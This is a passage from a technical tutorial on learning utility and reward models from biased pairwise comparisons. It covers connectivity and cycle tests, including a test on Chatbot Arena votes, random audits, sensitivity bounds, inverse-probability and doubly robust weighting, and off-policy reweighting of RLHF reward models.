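To check the pairs, the analyst draws a point for each design and a line between any two that the expert has compared. If the graph falls into separate parts, the analyst cannot tell from the answers how the utilities in one part relate to those in another. A connected graph can still have only a few comparisons joining two large parts.

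The Fiedler value measures how strongly the comparisons connect the designs. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of comparisons involving each design, and whose other entries are minus the number of comparisons between each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that their connectivity measure is equivalent to this value when each item has its own utility.

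Suppose the expert compared A with B 100 times, C with D 100 times, and B with C only 4 times. The Fiedler value is 3.9. It would be 39.8 if the same 204 comparisons were spread evenly over the three pairs. If the four designs are almost equally good, the standard error of the difference between A and D is 1.04 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The eigenvector for the Fiedler value shows that few comparisons connect A and B to C and D, because A and B have one sign and C and D the other.

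The analyst should also check whether one side won every comparison across the link. Even if B and C are equally good, there is a 1 in 8 chance that one of them wins all four comparisons, and the maximum-likelihood difference between the two groups is then infinite.

The graph for reward-model data usually consists of isolated pairs. For a linear utility function, the corresponding check is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Suppose every recorded pair trades ten newtons of force for one false reversal. The answers determine only p₁ − p₂, so weights of 1 and 0.5 fit them as well as weights of 3 and 2.5. But for a trade of ten newtons against 1.5 false reversals, the option with lower force has higher utility under the first weights, while the option with fewer false reversals has higher utility under the second.

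In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they chose the rejected item in each pair. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high. Connectivity also ignores the answers, so it cannot be used to detect that the model is wrong.

### Refitting with different weights

If the model is correct and selection depends only on recorded qualities, every reasonable way of weighting the comparisons should give the same utility function, apart from noise. DuMouchel and Duncan (1981; journal version 1983) turned this into a test for survey data in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*.

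The analyst fits the model with and without weights, then tests whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would produce. When the model is correct, the unweighted estimate is more precise, and the variance of the difference is the weighted variance minus the unweighted variance. If the utility weight on false reversals has a standard error of 0.20 in the weighted fit and 0.12 in the unweighted fit, the difference has a standard error of √(0.04 − 0.0144), or 0.16. A difference of 0.4 would be 2.5 standard errors.

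An ordinary regression program can test all the features together. For each feature, the analyst adds a second variable equal to the feature multiplied by the weight, and tests whether the added variables improve the fit.

DuMouchel and Duncan applied this to the years of schooling of 658 young Americans, from a survey that deliberately included extra low-income families. The weights ranged from 1 to 83. In their first model, the test gave a p-value of 0.056, and the two fits differed most on the mother's education, local unemployment, and race and sex. They therefore looked for interactions and found that an extra percentage point of unemployment went with about a fifth of a year more schooling for Black people and almost none for white people. After they added this and a curved effect of the mother's education that differed by sex, the p-value rose to 0.494. They advise some caution because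 they used the same data to choose the new terms.

For expert comparisons, an analyst who can estimate how likely each pair was to be recorded could weight the recorded pairs to resemble those the optimiser will consider. A simpler version is to fit the model separately to subsets of the pairs. Suppose the expert is indifferent among forces below 60 newtons. Pairs above that limit might give p₁ = 1.0 with a standard error of 0.15, and pairs below it p₁ = 0.1 with a standard error of 0.20. The gap of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.25, so a single straight line cannot describe both. The subsets must not depend on the answers, because separating the pairs that the safer detector won from those it lost will make the fits disagree even if the model is correct.

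DuMouchel and Duncan considered only linear regression, according to the documentation of jtools' *wgttest*, which runs the test in the statistics program R. Nordberg later validated the test for generalised linear models, which include the Bradley-Terry model with linear utility. For a neural network, the analyst can refit the model on many resampled records and see how much the gap varies.

A significant gap can have several causes, including effects that differ between groups (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, as summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist). Experts with different preferences could produce such a gap. In *Are survey weights needed?*, Bollen, Biemer and colleagues (2016) observe that researchers rarely test whether they need weights, although omitting necessary weights risks bias and adding unnecessary ones reduces precision.

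The test cannot detect a gap in the record, since reweighting the recorded projects does not add the missing ones. The manufacturer that spent at least half the budget on safety in every past project would get the same linear function from every subset and every set of weights, because that function fits all the recorded projects exactly.

### The cycle test

The answers can also show that no Bradley-Terry model fits them, whatever utilities the analyst assigns. Under the model, log-odds are differences in utility, so they add up to zero on the way from A to B to C and back to A:

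(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0

Xing proves that a set of utilities can exactly reproduce the log-odds of all compared pairs if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

Suppose the expert compares each pair 100 times:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Log-odds | Variance (1/wins + 1/losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 0.41 | 0.042 |
| B over C | 70 | 0.85 | 0.048 |
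| C over A | 45 | −0.20 | 0.040 |

The log-odds add up to 1.05, with a standard error of √0.130, or 0.36. The sum is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. The first two rows imply that A should beat C 78% of the time, but it did so only 55% of the time.

The test needs a lot of data. In the earlier example where the choice of pairs reversed a ranking, the log-odds added up to only 0.4. The analyst would need about 300 comparisons of each pair for that sum to reach two standard errors. The test is impossible if the department compared each new design only with the one in production, because the graph then has no cycles. If the expert ranked thirty designs and a program derived the pairs, the answers are automatically consistent.

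The sum can be zero even when the analyst's family of functions is wrong. If an expert's benefit levels off at 60 newtons, a utility function exists and the log-odds contain no cycle, but a linear function still fails. Xing also points out that a steady preference for familiar formats passes the test, because it acts like extra utility. Conversely, the noise model alone can make the sum nonzero. If B is better than C by 1, A is better than B by 1, and the expert's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the log-odds add up to −0.42 although a utility function exists. The discrepancy is much smaller for pairs that are close in utility.

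### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties, Xing kept pairs of language models with at least 100 remaining votes, then took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 43 independent cycles.

A weighted least-squares fit divides the log-odds into a part that utilities can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. Some remainder arises by chance even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. To find out how much, Xing fitted that model, simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it and repeated the calculation on each. The remainder averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of the simulated sets. The p-value for the real votes was 0.008, so the test rejects the Bradley-Terry model for these votes, whatever scores it assigns.

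The result depends somewhat on how Xing handled the data. The p-value was 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair, and again 0.008 with a minimum of 200. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06. When the analysis counted ties this way and also included sparsely compared pairs, the result was no longer significant.

The misfit is also small. After a rough correction for noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. For evenly matched models, this is an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate. No single cycle stood out. Combining votes from many users and on many kinds of question can also produce cycles. The analysis therefore shows that the scoring model is slightly wrong, but not why, or whether a different choice of pairs would change the ranking.

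### A random audit

The strongest check is to collect a small set of new comparisons. The analyst draws some pairs at random from the outcomes the optimiser considers, and forms others by pairing the optimiser's proposals with the best recorded designs. The expert judges the pairs in random order without knowing which designs the optimiser proposed. The analyst writes down the model's predictions beforehand and counts how many of the expert's answers match them.

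Suppose the model predicted 80% of the held-out answers from the old record, and the analyst wants to notice if agreement on the new pairs is only 65%. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of comparisons is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

In practice, the analyst would raise the alarm if 35 or fewer of the 50 answers agreed. This would happen 6% of the time if the true rate were 80%, and 81% of the time if it were 65%. Smaller drops require many more comparisons:

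| True agreement on new pairs | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 420 | 590 |
| 70% | 110 | 155 |
| 65% | 50 | 72 |
| 60% | 29 | 42 |

These figures treat the 80% as exactly known. If it is also estimated from a limited number of held-out comparisons, the analyst needs about 110 old and 110 new comparisons to tell 80% from 65%. The judgements must also be independent, so fifty answers derived from a ranking of eleven designs are not enough.

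Agreement can be lower even when the model is correct, because an optimiser concentrates on good designs. These are often close in utility, and close comparisons are harder to predict. The analyst should therefore compare the observed agreement with the rate that the model predicts for the same pairs. If the model gives its predicted winners an average probability of 68%, then 65% agreement does not suggest that the model is wrong.

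The audit should include the optimiser's proposals because a random set may contain none of them. The manufacturer's linear function gives the plan without safety spending a utility 0.25 higher than that of the best past project, but its true utility is 0.75 lower. With a noise parameter of 1, the plan's predicted win rate in direct comparisons is 56%, but its actual win rate is only 32%. About 25 comparisons would be enough to detect this difference with the same error rates as above.

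Random order removes the effect of position, but an expert who overlooks a fault in the old designs will probably overlook it in the new ones too. The audit also becomes biased if the expert skips the difficult pairs.

### What the records cannot reveal

Some explanations fit any set of answers equally well. In Xing's theory, any utilities and any level of attention reproduce the answers exactly if the default for each pair is

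default = log-odds − attention × difference in utility

Suppose an expert chooses A over B 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. A could be better by 0.5 with an attention of 1, or better by 5 with an attention of 0.1. B could even be better by 1, with an attention of 1, if the expert has a default of 1.5 in favour of A. More answers of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

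Response times may also help detect a biased sample. In the experiment where people judged the angles of two bars, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when their distances from it differed most. The response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of this difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the answer itself. Response times may not be as useful for an engineer's preferences.

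Selection on an unrecorded factor can be equally undetectable. In the example with quiet motors, designs with quality a won only 62% of comparisons against those without it, because the department had discarded the worst designs. A complete record would give the same 62% if a had a weight of 0.47 and motor noise didn't matter. If each design occurs in only one comparison, no calculation on the answers can distinguish the two cases. An audit with randomly chosen new designs could distinguish them, because designs with a would win 71% of the time in the biased case, but it would take about 150 comparisons between designs that differ in a.

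*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) gives a medical example of this problem. It studies programs that use an electrocardiogram (ECG) to detect blocked heart arteries. Hospitals can confirm the diagnosis only in patients whom doctors send for an invasive test. Doctors also consider symptoms and blood tests, so a patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the test only if something else is alarming. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore appear to be a sign of disease.

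Three programs trained on tested patients had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 for predicting which of them would need treatment to restore blood flow. Among untested patients, the same programs had an AUC of 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the change in outcome. But programs trained on types of heart attack with clearer ECG signs reached 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients and outcome.

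In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the problem by weighting the patients. Weights based only on the information available to the program did not prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true chance of being tested, which took the hidden information into account, restored useful predictions, but a real analyst would not have them.

### Sensitivity bounds

When the analyst cannot find out how answers were selected, a sensitivity bound shows how strong the selection would have to be to change the decision. Suppose A won 70 of 100 recorded comparisons with B, which gives log-odds of 0.85. If the department was at most Γ times as likely to keep an answer favouring one design as an answer favouring the other, the true log-odds lie between 0.85 − log Γ and 0.85 + log Γ. With Γ = 2, A's true win rate is between 54% and 82%. B could be the better design only if Γ is above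 2.3, and the analyst can ask the department whether a preference that strong is plausible.

If the department knows how many answers are missing, the analyst can bound A's share of the wins without assuming anything about Γ. With 30 missing answers, A's share of all 130 is between 70/130, or 54%, and 100/130, or 77%. With 50 missing, the range is 47% to 80%, so B may have won more often. A is certain to have won most of the comparisons if fewer than 40 answers are missing. Accounting for sampling error would widen these ranges.

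Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, consider the limits in such methods ad hoc and warn that the resulting bounds can be very loose. Their own bound applies when the analyst knows how common some of the selection factors are in the target population but not others. It reweights the data for the known factors and assumes the worst case for the rest. Suppose a model of the expert's answers is wrong on 10% of comparisons from warm-weather tests and 40% of those from cold-weather tests, and nobody knows how often the new detectors will operate in the cold. In the simplest version, the bound on the error rate is 40%, even if the average error rate in the recorded comparisons is 16%.

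This bound requires the data to include the remaining selection factors, and every kind of case in the target population to have some chance of entering the record. A department that keeps only successes violates the second condition. The analyst then needs an assumption about how fast utility can change outside the recorded region. The manufacturer, for example, has no record of a plan without safety spending. The nearest recorded project puts half the budget into safety and has a utility of 1.25. If moving the whole budget from safety to comfort could change utility by at most 2, moving half of it could change utility by at most 1. The plan's utility is therefore between 0.25 and 2.25, so the analyst cannot tell from the records whether it is better or worse than the best past project.

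## Correcting the estimate and collecting better comparisons

An analyst who finds that a record is biased can adjust the estimate or collect more comparisons. Adjusting the estimate requires no new answers from the expert. The standard way to adjust it is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each recorded comparison by one divided by the probability that it was recorded.

### Deriving the weights

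Let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of the expert's answer to comparison i under a candidate utility function. With a complete record, the analyst would choose the function with the highest sum of all the ℓᵢ. With an incomplete record, the analyst maximises

Σ Rᵢ ℓᵢ / πᵢ

where πᵢ is the chance that comparison i enters the record, and Rᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Since Rᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, each term averages πᵢ × ℓᵢ/πᵢ = ℓᵢ. The weighted sum therefore averages the sum for the complete record.

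Suppose an expert has compared pinch detectors that have a new sensor with detectors that have the old one 880 times, but the files hold only 100 of the answers:

| Test conditions | Comparisons made | On file | Weight | Wins for the new sensor on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature | 320 | 80 | 4 | 60 |
| Heat | 360 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| Cold | 200 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

The new sensor won 69% of the comparisons on file. With the weights, its win rate is (60 × 4 + 9 × 20) / 880, or 48%.

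The method works only if every relevant comparison had some chance of being recorded. If the department had filed no cold tests, there would be none to weight, just as no weight can supply the plans without safety spending that are missing from the manufacturer's data. The analyst must also know which factors determined what was recorded. The weights above are correct only if, at each temperature, the filed comparisons are a random selection of those made.

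Weighting the comparisons changes the errors of a misspecified model but doesn't remove them. Suppose the expert is indifferent among forces below 60 newtons, so recorded pairs below this limit give a slope of 0, while pairs above it give a slope of 1.0. If 90% of the recorded pairs are above the limit, a linear fit has a slope of about 0.9. If the optimiser will consider equal numbers of both kinds, weighting the recorded pairs to match lowers the slope to about 0.5. This is a better compromise for the optimiser's pairs, but still too low above 60 newtons and too high below.

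### What large weights cost

In the sensor example, the two cold comparisons represent 200. If one of them had gone the other way, the weighted win rate would have been 59% instead of 48%. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 880² / 28,480 ≈ 27

The 100 weighted comparisons thus carry about as much information as 27 equally weighted ones. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average and assumes all the answers are equally noisy.

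Analysts often clip the weights, which means setting an upper limit on them. With a limit of 20, the effective sample size rises to 56, and one cold answer changes the win rate by only 3 percentage points. But clipping also biases the estimate. Cold tests made up 23% of comparisons but now count for less than 6%, and the estimated win rate rises to 58%, which changes which sensor appears better. More data with the same limit would not remove this error. If the decision depends on the limit, the department needs more cold comparisons.

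### Why a weighted likelihood is not an ordinary one

A weighted likelihood raises the probability of each answer to the power of its weight, so an answer with a weight of 100 counts as 100 independent identical answers. If the analyst puts this likelihood into Bayes' rule, the posterior is as narrow as it would be after 880 answers, although the data carry only as much information as 27. Its standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 5.7. Rescaling the weights to sum to 100 still leaves it too small by a factor of 1.9.

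Rescaling them to sum to 27 gives roughly the right width for the overall win rate, but not for every parameter. A quality that varies only in cold tests has just two comparisons behind it. The sandwich formula handles this better. It estimates the variance as

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹, with J = Σ wᵢ² sᵢsᵢᵀ

where H is the curvature of the weighted log-likelihood at its peak (with the sign reversed) and sᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ. In the example, it gives the new sensor's log-odds a standard error of 0.37, compared with 0.07 for the uncorrected posterior.

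The weights can also be uncertain. If the test log were lost and the engineers remembered only that there had been between 100 and 400 cold comparisons, the weight of each cold answer would be between 50 and 200, and the new sensor's win rate between 54% and 39%. An analyst can carry this uncertainty to the decision with a simulation:

1. Draw a plausible set of recording probabilities.
2. Draw a new sample from the recorded comparisons with replacement, keeping together those that share an expert or a design.
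3. Compute the weights and fit a utility function.
4. Repeat this many times and let the optimiser average over the fitted functions.

The simulation can miss uncertainty where the record has very few comparisons. Both cold comparisons were losses, so no new sample can contain a cold win, and 13% of the samples contain no cold comparisons.

The analyst can also keep the ordinary likelihood and use the population only at the end, by estimating a separate win rate for each temperature and then averaging the three rates in proportion to the 320, 360 and 200 comparisons made. If every win rate is equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean is 53%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The mean is higher than the weighted 48% because two losses are weak evidence that the new sensor never wins in the cold. This approach gives a proper posterior, but it needs a model of how temperature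 affects the answers.

### Weights that depend on the answer

Horvitz and Thompson introduced this kind of weighting for surveys in 1952. *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) applied it to models of choice where people are sampled according to what they chose, as in a travel survey that interviews some people at bus stops and others in car parks. If researchers know what share of all travellers take the bus, they can correct the estimate by weighting each observed choice by that option's share in the population divided by its share in the sample.

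The same approach works when a department loses answers that favour one design. In the earlier example, the expert preferred A 62% of the time, but A won 77% of the recorded comparisons because half of the answers favouring B were missing. Giving each remaining answer for B a weight of 2 brings A's share back to 62%.

This works because the two answers to the same question get different weights. A weight that depends only on the pair multiplies A's wins and B's wins equally. This leaves their ratio unchanged, so the weight cannot correct a distortion within the pair, although it can change how much the pair counts relative to other pairs.

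### Wine purchases

Chen and colleagues use weights that depend only on the pair. They assume that the chance of observing a comparison between wines j and k is πⱼπₖ, where πⱼ is the chance that a customer comes across wine j. This chance is a logistic function of the wine's features, fitted to how often each pair appears in the data. They then choose the utilities that maximise

Σ log P(j preferred to k) / (πⱼπₖ) − κ‖θ‖²

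where θ contains all the parameters of the utility function and κ penalises large values. The program draws comparisons at random in proportion to their weights, which has the same effect as multiplying by the weights but makes each step simpler.

The data cover 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online retailer from 2021 to 2024. Chen and colleagues grouped the wines by region, grape and price. They held out one day's purchases from each week and tried to predict which categories customers would buy for the first time.

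| Method | New purchases found in the top 10 | New purchases found in the top 40 | First recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 9.1% | 21.4% | 4.1% |
| Most popular categories | 7.6% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| Wine features only | 3.8% | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| Customer similarity only | 3.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% |

The comparison does not include the full model without weights, so we can't credit the gain over the popularity list to weighting. The test also poorly measures whether the weights remove exposure bias, because the held-out purchases depended on what the shop showed its customers. A method can therefore score well by predicting what customers were shown rather than what they like.

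A bigger problem is that the weights cannot correct the bias within a pair. In the earlier example with two equally liked wines, 90% of customers saw wine A and 10% saw wine B, and A appeared to win 92% of the comparisons. A still wins 92% after weighting. More generally, suppose all customers buy wine j with the same probability bⱼ, independently of their other purchases. Among customers who buy exactly one of two wines, the odds that it is j rather than k are

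bⱼ(1 − bₖ) / (bₖ(1 − bⱼ))

A Bradley-Terry model with a utility of log(bⱼ/(1 − bⱼ)) for each wine reproduces these odds exactly. Its utilities combine taste with exposure. The model already fits every pair, so reweighting the pairs does not change the estimated utilities in a large sample.

Taste also affects the estimated recording probabilities, because Chen and colleagues count a pair as observed only if the customer bought one wine and not the other. Suppose every customer sees every wine, and 30% buy A, 3% buy B and 1% buy C. All pairs are equally visible and should have equal weights. But the pair A–B enters the data for 31.2% of customers, A–C for 30.4% and B–C for only 3.9%, so a model of visibility would imply that B and C are hard to find. The product formula also cannot reproduce these three figures, because that would require a probability π_A of 1.55, which is above 1.

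A log of what each customer saw would solve the problem. In the example with wines A and B, 9% of customers saw both, and among them each wine wins half of the comparisons. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) warn in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* that without such logs, we can't reliably tell from purchase histories whether customers never saw an item or didn't want it. In place of logs, their method relies on assumptions, such as that similar items tend to be shown at the same time.

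### When a cause of selection is missing

The simulation by Schubert and colleagues shows the same limitation with medical data. The simulated doctors test patients who have an alarming ECG or another warning sign that is not in the prediction program's data. This sign is present in 90% of patients with a disease that does not affect the ECG, and in 10% of the others.

With the settings in the paper, 32% of patients with the most normal ECG have this disease, but among those in this group whom doctors test, the rate is 74%. Among patients with the most alarming ECG, doctors test those with and without the sign equally often, so the rate among tested patients remains 32%. A program trained on tested patients therefore learns to associate a normal ECG with a higher risk of the disease.

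Weights based on the ECG are the same for all patients with the same ECG, so they don't change the 74%. Among untested patients, the program's AUC was 0.378 both with and without these weights. It rose to 0.638 with weights based on the true chance of being tested, which depends on the warning sign as well as the ECG. Among tested patients with the most normal ECG, this second weight is 0.11 for those with the sign and 19 for those without it.

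### Reweighting a reward model during training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so its developer can calculate the probability of each recorded answer the model wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these probabilities to correct the reward model as training proceeds.

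They attribute overoptimisation to a changed sampling distribution combined with a misspecified reward model. People compare answers that the language model wrote at the start of training, but training changes which answers it writes. When the reward model is misspecified, the version that best fits the old answers is usually not the best fit for the new ones.

To make the old comparisons represent the new distribution, each comparison of answers a and b gets the weight

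π_now(a) π_now(b) / (π_start(a) π_start(b))

where π_start and π_now are the answer's probabilities at the start of training and now. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons of answers from the starting model and train a reward model without weights.
2. Train the language model to score highly on this reward model.
3. Compute the weights with the updated language model and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons.
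4. Continue training the language model with the new reward model, but penalise its distance from the version used in step 3 instead of the starting version.

The developer can repeat the last two steps. In the tests, each round of training used 100,000 sampled answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. A larger reward model, instead of people, labelled the training comparisons and evaluated the results. The table gives the percentage of answers that this model rated above a reference answer.

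| Task and language model | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. For one model, the full procedure took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

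It is less clear how much of the gain came from the weights. A language model gives every answer a positive probability, so every comparison has a weight, but the weights can be very large. If their logarithms were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the 278,496 training comparisons would be only as informative as about 34 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is also proportional to the largest weight.

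They therefore flatten the weights by capping each one at 10 and raising the result to the power of 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.0023, and even a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of 10⁴³ has a weight of 0.91. As a result, the retrained reward model treats the original comparisons almost equally.

An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, supports this concern. In a single run with Pythia 1B, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the reference for the distance penalty raised it to 67.5%, and the full method with three rounds reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting. The rest may come from the weights or from retraining the reward model, which changes its random errors. The ablation didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have separated these explanations.

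A toy problem provides better evidence for the principle, because it used the full weights. The program had to choose two numbers, and the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Standard training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Retraining the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples brought the program close to the best solution in three rounds.

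### Combining weights with predictions

If a test log describes the comparisons that are missing from the files, the analyst can predict their answers. A doubly robust estimator combines such predictions with weighting. It replaces each answer with

ỹᵢ = mᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost, and mᵢ is the probability of a win according to a second model. The analyst then fits the utility function to the values ỹᵢ as if they were answers. If the recording probabilities are right, the second term cancels the errors in the predictions on average. If the predictions are right, the second term averages zero whatever the weights.

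Suppose 500 relevant comparisons come from warm tests and 500 from cold ones, and a new design wins 80% of the warm comparisons and 40% of the cold ones. Its true win rate is 60%. The files contain 250 warm and 50 cold comparisons, and the design wins 73% of these. A wrong prediction model might predict a 70% win rate under all conditions, and wrong weights might count all the recorded comparisons equally.

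| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 60% | 73% |

Large weights still make the estimate noisy. If a cold comparison has a predicted win probability of 0.7 and a recording probability of 0.1, a recorded loss is corrected to −6.3. For pairs that had no chance of being recorded, the estimate depends entirely on the predictions.

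### Correcting for actively chosen questions

A program that chooses the expert's questions can store the probability of each choice, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. If the program asks M questions from a pool of N without repeating any, the m-th question gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

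where q is the probability with which the program chose that question from those remaining. If it chose uniformly, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. As M approaches N, the weights approach 1, because the expert has then judged almost the whole pool and little remains to correct.

For example, thirty designs give 435 possible pairs, and the program asks about 50 of them. The first question's weight is 0.32 if it had a 1% chance of being selected, and 4.2 if it had a 0.05% chance.

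The correction requires every remaining pair to have some chance of being selected at each step. The EUBO rule of Lin and colleagues always selects the pair with the highest score, so the correction cannot be used with it. The program could instead draw pairs at random, giving higher-scoring pairs a higher probability.

Choosing questions adaptively needs no correction if the family of utility functions contains the true one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias from adaptive choice can help when a neural network learns from few examples, because it can offset overfitting. The correction is more useful for a simple, misspecified model, such as a linear utility function.

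### Learning from outcomes that nobody has judged

Sometimes the analyst has many examples of the outcomes that matter but no judgements of them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on comparisons from one domain and unjudged answers from another. A second network is trained to identify an answer's domain from the reward model's internal features. The reward model is trained to produce features that make this difficult while still predicting the recorded comparisons.

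They tested this on four kinds of transfer. When the comparisons were in English and the test answers in Korean, Thai or Chinese, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. For transfer from cleaned-up to ordinary internet text, it rose from 67.1% to 70.3%. With only ten judged examples from a set of safety comparisons, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. For transfer from short arguments to long student essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556, but two simpler methods reached 0.562 and 0.558.

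Wu and Choudhury also show that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old domain plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets of features. But even if the features match exactly, the expert's preferences may differ between the domains.

The method therefore suits differences that do not matter to the expert, such as language or spelling. It could make the reward model worse for the manufacturer whose past projects all spent at least half of the budget on safety. The safety share separates the recorded plans from the new ones, so training would tend to remove it from the features. The reward model would then be even less likely to give a low score to a plan without safety spending.

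### Reweighting experts

Weights can also correct for one group of experts giving too many of the answers. Suppose eight development engineers and two service engineers judge the pinch detectors, and the company wants both groups to count equally. The development engineers prefer A to B 80% of the time and the service engineers 30% of the time. If everyone answers equally often, A wins 70% of the comparisons. Dividing each group's desired share by its actual share gives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for development engineers' answers and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for service engineers' answers, which lowers A's win rate to 55%.

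If one expert answered 400 questions and another 10, the analyst should also divide each expert's weight by the number of answers they gave. With the weights above, the ten experts provide as much information as 6.4 equally weighted experts would. Asking the two service engineers another thousand questions would measure their preferences more precisely but would not show what other service engineers prefer. The simulation for uncertain weights should therefore resample experts rather than individual answers.

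The equal split is the company's decision and cannot be estimated from the data. Reweighting also doesn't turn a vote into a measure of average utility. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the fitted utility was still negative even when low-income students had their correct share of the answers.

### Rules for collecting comparisons

New comparisons can fill gaps that weighting cannot. Ackermann and colleagues say the alternative to their method is to collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers, but they consider this expensive and slow. An engineering department can reduce the expense by planning what to store and what to ask.

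The department should store failed trials as well as successful ones. If there are too many failures, it can keep a random tenth of them, marked as such, so that the analyst can give each one a weight of 10. In the earlier example with quiet motors, a design with quality a won only 62% of the recorded comparisons instead of 71%, because the department had discarded the worst designs. Keeping a marked tenth of those designs would let the analyst recover the 71% even if nobody had recorded the motor noise. For each comparison, the department should also store who judged it, how the pair was chosen, the order of presentation, and any ties or skipped questions.

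The analyst should draw some of the pairs at random. If every question has a one-in-ten chance of being a random draw from all relevant pairs, each pair is at least a tenth as likely to be selected as it would be under purely random sampling. The weights therefore cannot exceed 10, and the analyst doesn't have to clip them.

*Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) uses a simulation to show a risk of choosing whom to compare by past success. The simulation ranked 400 people in two equal groups with the same distribution of skill, using judges biased against one group. Each round selected a fifth of the people and paired them at random. When people with a high provisional rank were more likely to be selected, the error increased for the disadvantaged group, because its members were compared less often.

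Selecting three times as many people from the disadvantaged group did not reliably solve the problem. With one common ranking method, it moved the group's members towards both ends of the ranking. This improved their representation at the top at first, but the effect faded as comparisons accumulated, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on this oversampling. The judges' bias is a response bias, so asking about the same people more often does not remove it.

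Once the analyst has used the comparisons from an audit to test the model, they should add them to the record, including those of the optimiser's own proposals. The analyst then refits the utility function and runs the optimiser again.

For the manufacturer, the proposal to test is the plan without safety spending. With a noise parameter of 1, the best past project should win 68% of its comparisons with this plan. No linear function can match both these answers and the old record, so the analyst has to use a utility function in which the benefit of safety levels off.

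Suppose the analyst uses the earlier family in which this benefit stops at an unknown share of the budget, equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 50%. Before the new questions, the optimiser puts 37.5% of the budget into safety, which gives a true utility of 1.06. If the past project wins 17 of 25 comparisons, the safety share rises to about 43.5% and the true utility to 1.15. If it wins 68 of 100, the share rises to about 47% and the true utility to 1.20, close to the maximum of 1.25.
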